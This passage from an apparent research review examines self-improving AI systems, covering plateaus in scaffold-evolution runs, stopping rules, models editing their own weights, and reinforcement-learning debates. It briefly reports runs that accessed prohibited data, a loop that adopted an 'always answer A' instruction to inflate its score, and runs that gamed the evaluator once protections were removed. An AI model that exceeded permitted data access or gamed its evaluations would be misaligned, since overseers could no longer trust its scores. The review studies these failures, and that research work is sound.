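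In runs that improved, the first candidate typically accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. An audit found that 22 of the 75 runs had accessed prohibited data. In 25 of 28 improving runs with no audit findings, the first gain was the largest.

Part of this pattern comes from the starting point. An agent that scores 1 percent is mostly broken. On the software repair tasks, for example, the untuned model could not follow the required format for its actions, so fixing that brought a large gain at once. A run that starts from a working agent may have no such easy early gain. The Self-Improving Coding Agent started from a working agent and made a large jump as late as round 9.

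Later gains were rarer as well as smaller. In runs with five or more candidates, new bests were less than half as frequent in the second half of the period after the first candidate as in the first half. Chance alone could produce a fall of that size. If eleven equally good candidates arrive in random order, the $k$-th has a $1/k$ chance of being the best so far, which averages 29 percent for candidates 2 to 6 and 11 percent for candidates 7 to 11. To account for this, Xiao and colleagues shuffled the order of the candidates within each run. Early candidates set new bests more often than in the shuffled runs, so the improving models were making real progress at first. Late candidates set new bests no more often than in the shuffled runs.

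In the longest run, which had 16 candidates, Astra made two late gains. Both times it revised the scaffold and then retrained the small model to fit it. One of its runs on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, shows why the order matters:

| Scaffold | Weights | Selection tasks solved, of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Untrained | 30 |
| Earlier | Trained with the earlier scaffold | 35 |
| Revised | Trained with the earlier scaffold | 34 |
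| Revised | Untrained | 38 |
| Revised | Retrained with the revised scaffold | 42 |

If a hill-climbing search had changed only the trained agent's scaffold, the score would have dropped from 35 to 34, and the search might have discarded the change. It would then have appeared stuck at 35, even though one more change on top of the discarded one would have brought the score to 42. But the final version solved only 22 of 51 test tasks, so the progress was much smaller than the selection score suggested.

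The small agent could probably have improved further when its gains slowed. On terminal tasks, Astra's agents averaged 24 percent, the best result of the five models, while the reference agent, which has the same kind of network, scored 46 percent. The reference weights came from a much larger training effort, so the budget in these experiments may have been too small. Xiao and colleagues give more weight to poor judgement by the models making the modifications. When training brought no gain on terminal tasks, Qwen3.8-max attributed this to a lack of data, generated more and trained again. Astra abandoned training after one bad comparison. The models making the modifications stayed fixed throughout, so a better small agent could not lead to better modifications.

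### Revising the same code

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested a simpler loop. They gave a coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems, and repeated this five times under each of six conditions. The score was the share of a problem's tests that passed. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain in the best score so far fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 over the three revisions. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033.

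The loop dropped solved problems, so these rates count only the attempts that could still improve. Sonnet improved 42 percent of them at the first revision, 36 percent at the second and 22 percent at the third. Haiku improved 16, 7 and 9 percent. Improvement still slowed somewhat, at least for Sonnet, but the remaining problems were also the harder ones.

These rounds changed only the agent's answer, not the agent itself. Nothing it wrote for one problem helped it with the next, so the experiment is relevant to self-modification mostly by analogy.

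Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues collected 401 work sessions from a software company where programmers used AI, and counted how many lines each commit (a saved set of changes) added or deleted. In 70 percent of the sessions with more than one commit, the amount of change fell as the session went on. This pattern depended on the order of the commits, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled them.

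The curve had the same shape in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. Each commit in those sessions changed about 86 percent as much code as the one before, compared with 77 percent in the AI sessions. A programmer who changes less and less code may just be finishing the job. The bounded-gain result correctly predicts the shape of the curve, but so do people's ordinary work habits, and we can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

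### When to stop a run

In *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) tried to detect when another round is no longer worth running. Their main experiments used SkillOpt, which repeatedly edits a document of instructions for a frozen model and keeps edits that raise the score on a fixed set of validation tasks.

Their detector compares each proposed version with the current one, task by task, even if SkillOpt then rejects the proposal. Let $X$ be 1 if the proposal fixes a task, $-1$ if it breaks one and 0 if nothing changes. The detector keeps an imaginary stake and multiplies it, for every task, by

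$$1+\lambda(\varepsilon - X),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest average gain worth having, here 1 percentage point, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The stake grows when proposals bring less than $\varepsilon$. Once it has grown twentyfold, the detector stops the run. It also opens a fresh stake each round, so that early successes can't hide a later stall.

With 200 validation tasks and $\lambda = 0.5$, a round that changes no answers multiplies the stake by $1.005^{200} \approx 2.7$, so the run ends after four such rounds. With 24 tasks, it would end after about 25.

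On SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, the detector stopped the run at round 4 and returned the version from round 1. That version answered 82.4 percent of new questions correctly, compared with 77.2 percent for the starting version and 82.0 percent for the version selected from a full run of 40 rounds. The other 39 rounds therefore brought no measurable benefit, which is fairly strong evidence of an early plateau, at least for a system that can change only a document of instructions. On SpreadsheetBench, validation accuracy rose from 37.5 to 70 percent over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11, and the detector never stopped the run.

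The detector is a sensible way to save money, but it isn't designed to find late jumps. Suppose each round has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a change worth 30 points. The expected gain is only 0.06 points per round, far below the threshold, so stopping would be correct by the detector's standard, even though a run of 5,000 rounds would almost certainly find the change. The method also relies on the expected gain staying below the threshold once it falls there, and nobody knows whether it does in long runs.

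Yin and colleagues point out that a flat score gives little information about the quality of the system's proposals. If the system rejects a proposal, the score stays the same whether the proposal was nearly good enough or terrible.

A late jump in score can also look like a breakthrough on a graph without being an advance. In a run on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, SkillOpt improved early and then made little progress for many rounds. Its validation score rose sharply at round 16 because it had accepted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, and "A" happened to be the correct answer unusually often.

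### Agents that learn from games

Singh and colleagues allowed a richer kind of change, since their frozen models built up tools and notes as they played. The runs lasted 20 rounds in chess, small-board Go and Hex, and 40 in NetHack, a long dungeon game. The results varied widely, as these scores from games outside the training set show:

| Model and game | Start | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
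| Claude Fable 5, chess | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, chess | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, chess | about 0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hex | 40% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Go | 40% | 10–25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, NetHack | about 2,000 points | about 6,000 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NetHack | about 570 points | about 420 points |

To estimate when a model stops improving, Singh and colleagues fitted a curve that rises and then approaches a limit. On this estimate, Opus 5.5 had made 90 percent of its gain in NetHack by round 11 of 40. Because a curve of this kind always levels off, the fit can estimate where a plateau would be but can't show whether there is one.

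Some of the flat and falling scores had ordinary explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna made almost no progress in chess, and it did not use its saved tools at about 98 percent of the moves where one was relevant. GPT-5.5 used its tools at nearly every relevant move from round 2 to round 8, but at no more than half of them afterward, although the tools had not changed. Opus 5 improved substantially in Go until a mistake in one of its own tools made it play badly at the last checkpoint. These agents may still have been performing far below what their models could do.

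The best candidate for a new ability in these studies comes from Fable 5, which wrote its own chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves. After a mistake left its king under attack, Fable 5 added a search for ways out of check. After it failed to win from winning positions, it changed how the engine handled repeated positions, which can end a game in a draw. It also gave the engine more time in endgames. Each later game started with all of these changes.

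The agent's play therefore depends on a series of earlier changes, so it passes the fourth test for an emergent capability, but it is less likely to pass the first. Chess engines are a common programming exercise, and the model had almost certainly seen many in training. Singh and colleagues did not give the starting agent the same budget to write an engine before its first game. If it could have written one with that budget, the run mainly elicited and debugged something the model already knew. Even then, a chess test at round 0 would have badly underestimated how well the agent could play by round 20.

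### Progress after a plateau

One way out of a plateau is to change how the system searches. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AEvo, a system built to do this. Its meta agent reads the record of past candidates and failures, then edits the search procedure, or the goals, notes and tools of the searching agent. The search runs for a while before the next edit. Neither agent has access to the evaluator.

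The longest run tried to speed up a program for a simulated processor. The score is the number of processor cycles, so lower is better. These are the best results from three runs of up to 100 rounds, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| System | Cycles | Round of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| AEvo | 1,138 | 99 |
| Codex, a coding agent working on its own | 1,667 | 4 |
| OpenEvolve, which uses a fixed search procedure | 2,464 | 100 |
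| Hyperagents | 3,015 | 98 |

AEvo improved in steps separated by flat stretches, and a late jump produced its best result. Extending a single run from 100 to 200 rounds lowered the count from 1,138 to 1,121, a further improvement of only 1.5 percent.

OpenEvolve and Hyperagents both reached their best result on this task in the last few rounds, so neither had stopped improving completely, though Zhang, Gu and colleagues describe them as flattening out.

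All of this looks like further tuning. The run produced faster versions of one program, as the researchers had asked. In a separate run on abstract puzzles, the meta agent added repeated sampling, fixed a fault in how the agent read its feedback, and later discarded old feedback and asked for more varied answers. These are standard techniques. Two further revisions then made the results worse. Still, a system that can choose among such techniques has a better chance of getting past a stall than one with a fixed procedure.

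The late gains also depended on a protected evaluator. When the researchers removed the software that both protected the evaluator and organized the records, two of three runs began to game the evaluation and produced no valid result.

A second way to get past a plateau is to change the feedback. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chooses new training data for a model with 35 billion parameters, retrains it and checks its score on a target benchmark. If the gain per unit of new data stays below a threshold for several rounds, the system breaks the overall score down by type of failure. At the next plateau it adds harder tasks, and after that, related benchmarks. It still tests every new version on the original target benchmark.

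The researchers compared the two kinds of feedback separately on eight benchmarks of long-document reading and instruction following. With only the target score as feedback, the best versions averaged 66.4. With changing feedback and a comparable amount of new data, they averaged 73.7, and they scored higher on all eight benchmarks. So at least some of the plateaus under the first method happened because the agent could no longer tell from the average score what to fix, not because further improvement was impossible. In one case, a breakdown of the score showed that the format of the training examples was making the model write answers so long that they got cut off.

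That repair resembles the format repairs in *Hyperagents*. Other gains probably reflect skills that the model acquired in training, but the researchers had set those skills as targets, so they are not emergent in the sense used here. The system also revised its improvement procedure as it went along, which led to a more interesting result. The researchers froze the revised procedure and applied it to seven other kinds of task, including mathematics and medicine. With one agent model, the average score was 37.2, compared with 30.3 under the standard procedure. With another, it was 42.3, compared with 35.7. The system had apparently become better at improving models in general, although the designers had built it to do that.

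### Reading a plateau

A flat stretch in the graph may mean that the system has reached a ceiling. It may also mean that the test no longer detects or guides progress, or that the next advance is rare and hasn't happened yet. The graph can look the same in all three cases.

Researchers can check fairly easily whether a test is too easy or its score too coarse to show further gains, by trying harder tasks or a finer score. They should also check the scoring software. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues first ran their scorer on patches they knew to be correct, 23 of 50 failed. If they hadn't noticed, no improvement in the model would have raised its score on those problems, and they might have blamed the model.

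Comparison with a better system can rule out some supposed ceilings. The reference agent in *CoEvoBench* showed that the small agent could do better, but not that the loop could have improved it that far. Repeating the run also helps. Astra's three telecom runs had the same starting agent and budget but ended at 37, 96 and 88 percent, so anyone who saw only the first might have placed the ceiling much too low.

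Rare steps are harder to exclude. AEvo's main runs on open-ended tasks stopped after 25 rounds without improvement. If an advance has the same independent chance of appearing in every round, a rule like this would often end the run too early:

| Chance per round | Chance that 25 rounds pass without it | Chance that it appears within 5,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 28% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 78% | almost 100% |
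| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 99.5% | 63% |

Even 200 rounds without gains would rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, only advances with more than about a 1.5 percent chance of occurring in each round. The chance might be zero, but long evolutionary runs have sometimes produced important innovations after very long waits.

Based on these studies, a system with a fixed model, task list and search method will probably make most of its score gains early, and another hundred rounds will add little. The studies provide much less evidence about whether a new kind of ability could appear at round 5,000. Researchers usually set a short budget or stop a run once its score goes flat, which saves money but means that almost nobody has watched what happens after a long plateau.

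## Experiments that change the model's weights

Several groups have let a model change its own weights, which in principle removes the limit that frozen weights place on its capabilities. In some systems, the model writes training data and an ordinary training algorithm uses it to update the weights. In others, the model edits its weights directly.

### Notes that become training data

SEAL (Self-Adapting Large Language Models), which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, has the model write its own training data. It works in two loops, according to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*. The inner loop makes a self-modification. The model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, a set of notes that restate the passage or draw conclusions from it. Software fine-tunes the model on the notes, then tests it with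 questions without showing it the passage again. The outer loop improves the modification policy by training the model to write more self-edits like those that led to better answers.

The main test used a model with 7 billion weights, which answered about 33 percent of the questions before it had learned anything from the passages. Training on the raw passages barely helped. Training on the model's own notes as well raised the score to 39.7 percent. After two rounds of the outer loop, the score reached 47.0 percent, slightly above the 46.3 percent that Zweiger and colleagues got with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. So the model got better at teaching itself, but the new facts all came from the passages, and two rounds are too few to show where the improvement would stop.

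Zweiger and colleagues also trained the model on self-edits for a series of passages, one after another, and retested it on the earlier passages. Its accuracy on those fell as the edits accumulated, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, though it did not collapse completely. Each round of training adjusts weights that also store older knowledge, and SEAL's reward depends only on the newest passage.

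Forgetting could matter a great deal in a long run. If each edit erased 1 percent of what remained of an earlier lesson, 45 percent of the lesson would remain after 80 edits and almost none after 1,000. Forgetting is less of a problem for a scaffold, because adding a file leaves the other files unchanged. A system that changes weights can retest old abilities before it accepts an edit, but the list of abilities to retest grows with the run.

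### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights through a Python session that blocked every kind of training. The model saw its graded answers to practice math problems. It could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, to compare its answers with and without a weight edit or to read its hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer.

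In one session, the model noticed that most of its answers ran out of tokens, while 96 percent of those that finished were correct. It compared its hidden states in 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and took the direction $u$ in which the two groups differed. Then it changed two matrices in layer 8 by

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W,$$

which weakens what the layer writes along that direction by 5 percent. Earlier edits to later layers had made its answers worse, and it had dropped them. The final edit raised accuracy on 490 held-out problems from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

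A second series of eight sessions did better. Here the software tested each finished edit on 256 reserved practice problems, and the model then chose whether to submit it. It withdrew in five sessions and submitted in three:

| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raises one setting in 7 layers | +2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | Reverses and amplifies one direction in the last layer | +6.6 points | 61.3% |
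| 8 | Raises one setting slightly in 48 layers | +2.5 points | 63.8% |

Every session started from the original weights, so the three edits are separate attempts at the same job, although the abstract describes each as "improving on the last". Three independent results would come out in rising order by luck one time in six. Nobody has yet reported what happens if session 9 starts from the weights that session 8 produced.

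The reserved problems were a poor guide to which edit was best. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on them, but one was nearly worthless and the other was the best of the series. A hill climber that relied on this check would have chosen the edit from session 2. One likely reason is that the check cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, while the final test allowed 16,384.

The gains seem to come almost entirely from finishing more answers. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so dividing the score by the share of answers that finished gives the accuracy among finished answers:

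| Version | Finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| Session 2 | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86.1% |
| Session 8 | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86.3% |

The values in the last column hardly change. The edited model reasons about as well as before but gets stuck less often, which makes this a fairly pure case of elicitation. In one example, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens.

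A second experiment tested whether the model could find a planted fault. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the model, which then solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one and found an outlier 1,397 times the median. It capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which raised the copy's score to 33.0 percent. Capping only the matrix it had identified would have raised the score to 55.0 percent, close to the original 58.5. The repair also restored most of the copy's ability to answer questions about images, though the model had tested it only on text.

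Smaller models in the same family failed at both jobs. The 2-billion-weight version made no edits. The 4-billion version added random noise and withdrew its edits at the end after every test failed. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5 percent to zero. Each result comes from a single session, so the size at which the skill appears is uncertain. Still, it's plausible that useful self-editing requires some minimum competence at running experiments, and that a system below that level mostly damages itself.

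Each of these sessions had a limit of three hours, so 1,000 in a row would take up to 125 days on one graphics processor, not counting the final tests. That is cheap enough to make a run of thousands of weight edits realistic, whereas a run of that many edits with the Darwin Gödel Machine would be too expensive at its 2025 prices.

### Four nights of self-editing

The same group then let edits accumulate. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) put a 27-billion-weight agent in a simulated household, where it reads descriptions of rooms and types actions. After each stretch of work, which they call a day, the agent spends a night studying its record and may edit its weights. Each night starts from the weights left by the previous one.

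The agent found that 1,366 of its 4,418 practice steps ended without an action because it reached the 512-token reply limit while still reasoning. It traced this to a direction in its hidden states and changed one matrix in an early attention layer. The agent ran 13 tests of its own before a final check on 256 reserved tasks, where the edit reduced the share of steps that ended without an action by 6.3 percentage points.

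On held-out tasks, the agent completed 45.2 percent with the edit and 41.6 percent without it. It wasted 39.5 percent of its steps instead of 45.9 percent. These figures come from thousands of episodes, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But it again came from the agent finishing more of its replies. The share of steps with an action rose by about an eighth and the share of completed tasks by about a twelfth, so better decisions can explain little of the improvement. A higher token limit might have fixed part of the problem without any edit.

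Fan and colleagues describe this as "multi-round" and "continual" self-improvement. The loop allows multiple rounds, but in four nights the agent kept only one edit, on the second night. It kept no edits from the two later nights, which started from the improved agent. Two failures are far too few to establish a plateau. The strict final check also protected the agent from harmful edits, including one that had looked good in its own small tests.

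### From 7.9 to 48.1 percent

A much larger jump came from a model that edited another model. In a post on 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced what they called weight-space programming. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) defines this as a language model reading and writing a network's weights directly, guided by a plain-language specification and without gradient descent.

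*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 of the roughly 800 million weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, or 0.016 percent. After the edits, the small model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Those two scores alone do not establish that the model had learned mathematics.

The edited model had mostly stopped getting stuck in repetitive loops. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that 93 percent of the original model's answers reached a limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 33.1 percent after the edit. The original model finished so few answers that its score could hardly have been much higher, however good its reasoning was. The edit also raised the score for following instructions from 21 to 62.3 percent, as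 one would expect if it had fixed a fault that affected everything the model wrote.

Astra then tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself, but produced no significant gain in mathematics. Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause that a small edit could remove. The result is a useful control, although the two models also differ in size and design.

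Running the unedited model repeatedly on each problem would test the elicitation explanation directly. If it had the same 7.9 percent chance on every problem, eight attempts at each would solve 48 percent of them at least once. Its chances surely differ between problems, so it would need more than eight attempts to reach 48 percent, but probably not thousands. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) adds, citing an analysis by Pyke, that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. Those settings control how a model picks each token and cannot teach it anything.

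The size of a jump is therefore a bad guide to whether a capability is new. A fault that blocks nearly every answer can hide a lot of ability, including a dangerous skill, until a tiny change fixes the fault.

The edit also shows less understanding of weights than it may appear to. Astra's successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, during which it used Python and repeatedly tested on practice problems, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an edit which improves a benchmark may have come from search rather than understanding. This distinction matters less for long runs, because they are good at search.

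### Writing a new ability into a network

Astra can also write a small network from scratch. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the MIT experiments in three days. Given a description of the video game Breakout and its code, Astra wrote, in a single reply and without tools, networks that scored 514, 550 and 307. It did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it was not copying a network from memory.

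In this case the network does gain an ability, since all its weights started at zero. But Astra supplied that ability by designing a simple program and translating it into weights. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two models independently turned one of these networks back into Python code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Every model that Goworek and colleagues tried also played better with a program than with a network.

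They then asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a task that no short program solves well. Astra's networks averaged 50 percent accuracy. A basic method that compares each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82 percent, and ordinary training gets 97 percent. So at present, writing weights directly only adds abilities that a scaffold could already hold as code, and in a worse form, while abilities that depend on many faint patterns still need training.

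Models from late 2025 could not write a network's weights, those from July 2026 did it badly, and Astra did it well in September. Goworek and colleagues suspect the skill was a side effect of further training, perhaps on long coding tasks, and they know of nobody who set out to build it. If they are right, ordinary development produced the skill unintentionally within about a year, but nobody outside the companies can check what the training contained.

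A system can also combine code and training in one network. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), a company blog post, describes an agent that watches a network during training, finds what the network fails to learn and inserts small programs as extra layers. On a set of classical algorithms, the original network failed at input sizes between those in its training data, even after twice as much training. The added layers raised accuracy at these sizes from 33 to 79 percent. This looks more like acquisition than anything in the weight-editing experiments, because a reasonable amount of extra training did not produce the same ability. However, the agent could already write the programs, and it was changing a different network. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did something similar to itself, its score on two mathematics competitions rose from 64 to 71 percent. All these figures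 are the company's own.

### Thousands of updates under a fixed rule

Reinforcement learning changes weights on a far larger scale. In its usual form for mathematics and code, the model makes several attempts at a problem and a program checks each result. A common update rule, GRPO, gives attempt $i$ the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the average reward in the group and $s_r$ the standard deviation. Training then makes the steps of above-average attempts more likely. People choose this rule and it stays the same throughout, so a model that gets better at mathematics does not get better at updating itself.

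If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. Suppose the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts each time training returns to the problem. One visit has a 1.6 percent chance of including at least one success, but 100 visits have an 80 percent chance. So long training can find a rare solution and make it common. Researchers have long disputed whether it can do more than that.

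DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, started much of the interest. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a required format, and over thousands of updates the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The model also began to write longer answers and to go back over its own steps, which nobody had asked for. Later in 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reported that base models already showed this kind of self-checking before any reinforcement learning. (A base model is one that has had only its general training on text.)

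### Base models given enough attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the pass@k comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* to test models before and after reinforcement learning. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

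One base model solved every AIME 2024 problem that its trained version solved, plus four of the 30 that the trained version never did. Longer training strengthened the pattern. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more reliable at picking good lines of reasoning from those it already had, but that it also loses some others.

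Rare successes on AIME may be lucky guesses. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes and found valid arguments for most of the problems. They also found the same pattern in programming, where guessing hardly ever works. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) still considered guessing a serious problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they counted a success only if the answer was correct and another model judged the reasoning correct too. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME even at large $k$. Their result depends on how well the judging model spots bad reasoning, but it weakens the claim that base models catch up everywhere.

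### Longer training and harder tasks

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia suspected that earlier runs had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 updates on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Long runs tend to stall as the model's answers become too alike. To prevent this, the team penalized the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with the current version.

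Accuracy with one attempt rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. On some tasks the trained model did better than the starting model at every number of attempts. One of these was boxnet, a puzzle that was not in the training set and that the starting model never solved. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. In mathematics, where it was already good, pass@k at large $k$ often stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

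The result is less decisive for two reasons. A small model that scores zero on an unusual puzzle may be getting the answer format wrong, as the starting agents in *Hyperagents* did. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also tested the same trained model with many attempts and found that it had generally lost more solutions than it had gained. Both papers can be right, since a model can gain some abilities and lose others in the same run.

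Experiments with invented tasks avoid most of these problems because the researchers know exactly what the model has seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model string operations with meaningless names. One might reverse a string, for example, and another might repeat it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that applied one operation to the result of another.

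After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, the model solved deeper combinations than any in its training. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not have this effect, and neither did ordinary supervised training on the same two-function problems. On the harder combinations, the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training widened with more attempts, whereas it should have narrowed if reinforcement learning only elicited abilities the model already had. The skill of combining functions was general enough to carry over to a number game, but only if the model already knew the game's basic operations.

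*DELTA-Code* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn to solve programming problems that it had initially failed in every one of many attempts. It used families of problems that the model could not have seen before. Rewarding only complete solutions gave the model nothing to learn from, so the researchers first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. Rewards stayed near zero for a long time, then rose sharply as the model reached almost perfect accuracy. The new skill extended to related problems and to some recombinations of what the model had learned, but much less to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

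This is about as close as these studies come to a late jump in ability, and it happened under a fixed update rule. But the partial credit, which people had added, mattered a great deal because it let the model make progress before its first full success.

### Where the two sides may agree

The results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. A model that completes each step of a task with probability 0.5 finishes a 20-step task too rarely to learn from it. It finishes a ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough for a long run to learn from. If training on those successes raises the success rate per step to 0.9, the model will complete a 20-step task 12 percent of the time before it has practised any. Further training can then make it reliable at 20 steps, and after that it can start on 40-step tasks.

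Each stage only strengthens something the model could already do occasionally, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But after several stages, the model does things that the starting model would not have done in any realistic number of attempts, as ProRL's results suggest. The sequence of tasks makes the difference, because a run on a fixed set of problems already within reach gives the model little to build on.

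*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this account. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they could control what the models knew before reinforcement learning began. They found gains at pass@128 only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were hard but not out of reach. The models also needed at least a little earlier exposure to an unfamiliar type of problem before reinforcement learning could extend their skills to it.

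### Strategies that came from self-play

Self-play supplies such a sequence of tasks automatically, because the opponent improves along with the player. DeepMind's AlphaZero began learning chess by playing random moves. In nine hours, it played about 44 million games against itself and went through 700,000 updates to its weights. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155 and losing 6. It often gave up pieces for a lasting advantage in position, a style that nobody had programmed or directly rewarded.

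AlphaZero's designers rewarded it for winning, so they selected for its overall strength. Its particular strategies are closer to emergent capabilities. Training also cannot have elicited them, because the network started with random weights and had no chess ability.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) is more useful for thinking about plateaus. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored if none of them could be seen, and the seekers scored otherwise. Nothing in the reward mentioned the objects, but new strategies kept appearing:

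| Strategy | Games played, roughly |
|---|---|
| Hiders build a shelter from boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb over the walls | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps out of reach first | 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it across the floor | 380 million |
| Hiders lock the boxes as well | 460 million |

The fourth strategy appeared 270 million games after the third, more than twice the number played before the third appeared. Someone who stopped at 200 million games would have had good reason to think the agents would develop no more strategies. Riding a box also depended on a quirk in the simulated physics that the designers had not planned for, so a check of the agents at any earlier stage would have missed it.

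The agents' strategies were new relative to the starting network, but they were specific to one small environment. When Baker and colleagues tried the agents on other tasks, such as counting objects or building from a plan, the benefits of their earlier training were small and mixed.

### What carries over to self-modification

Hide-and-seek and *DELTA-Code* show that a long period without progress can end in a new ability, even when the rule for making changes never improves. A self-modifying system with a fixed meta agent could in principle do the same. In both experiments, though, some form of pressure or partial credit kept pushing the learner toward new behavior. Most self-modification runs use a fixed list of tasks, which provides much less of that push.

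The 700,000 updates behind AlphaZero are a poor guide to how many rounds a coding agent would need, because each update is tiny, like the changes in Schmidhuber's 1997 experiment. Games can also be scored quickly and exactly, while evaluating a large software project may take hours and produce an unreliable result.

Self-modification also has risks that a fixed update rule mostly avoids. A model can usually still learn after a poor gradient step, but the 9-billion-weight model could not answer a single problem after it edited itself. However, a system that can change its modification policy might invent its own curriculum or partial credit, which people had to supply in the experiments with programming problems. Nobody has shown this over a long run, though SEAL's outer loop is a small step toward it.

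Changes to weights and changes to scaffolds may soon be hard to separate. In *CoEvoBench*, Astra retrained a small model as one step in its work on a scaffold. If each round of a self-modification run included 2,000 reinforcement learning updates, as many as ProRL used, 100 rounds would include 200,000 updates. A run with few rounds could therefore contain a very large amount of training.

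## Long program searches run by language models

The longest runs in which language models write the changes are searches for programs. A model edits a program, such as a routine for multiplying matrices, software scores the new version, and later edits start from the best versions so far. These searches come closest to thousands of rounds, partly because many computers can test edits at once. But the changes accumulate in the program, while the system that runs the search stays mostly fixed.

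### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model that writes code with an automatic evaluator that catches wrong ideas. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues in *Nature*, gives the details.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. In eight dimensions the grid has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ points. FunSearch evolved a short function that gives every point a priority, and a fixed program then went through the points in order of priority, adding each one that didn't complete a line. This raised the size of the largest known cap set in eight dimensions from 496 points to 512, according to slides from Google DeepMind. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist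 at New York University, thought the excitement was unwarranted and judged the contribution to mathematics "not unusually great" in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024).

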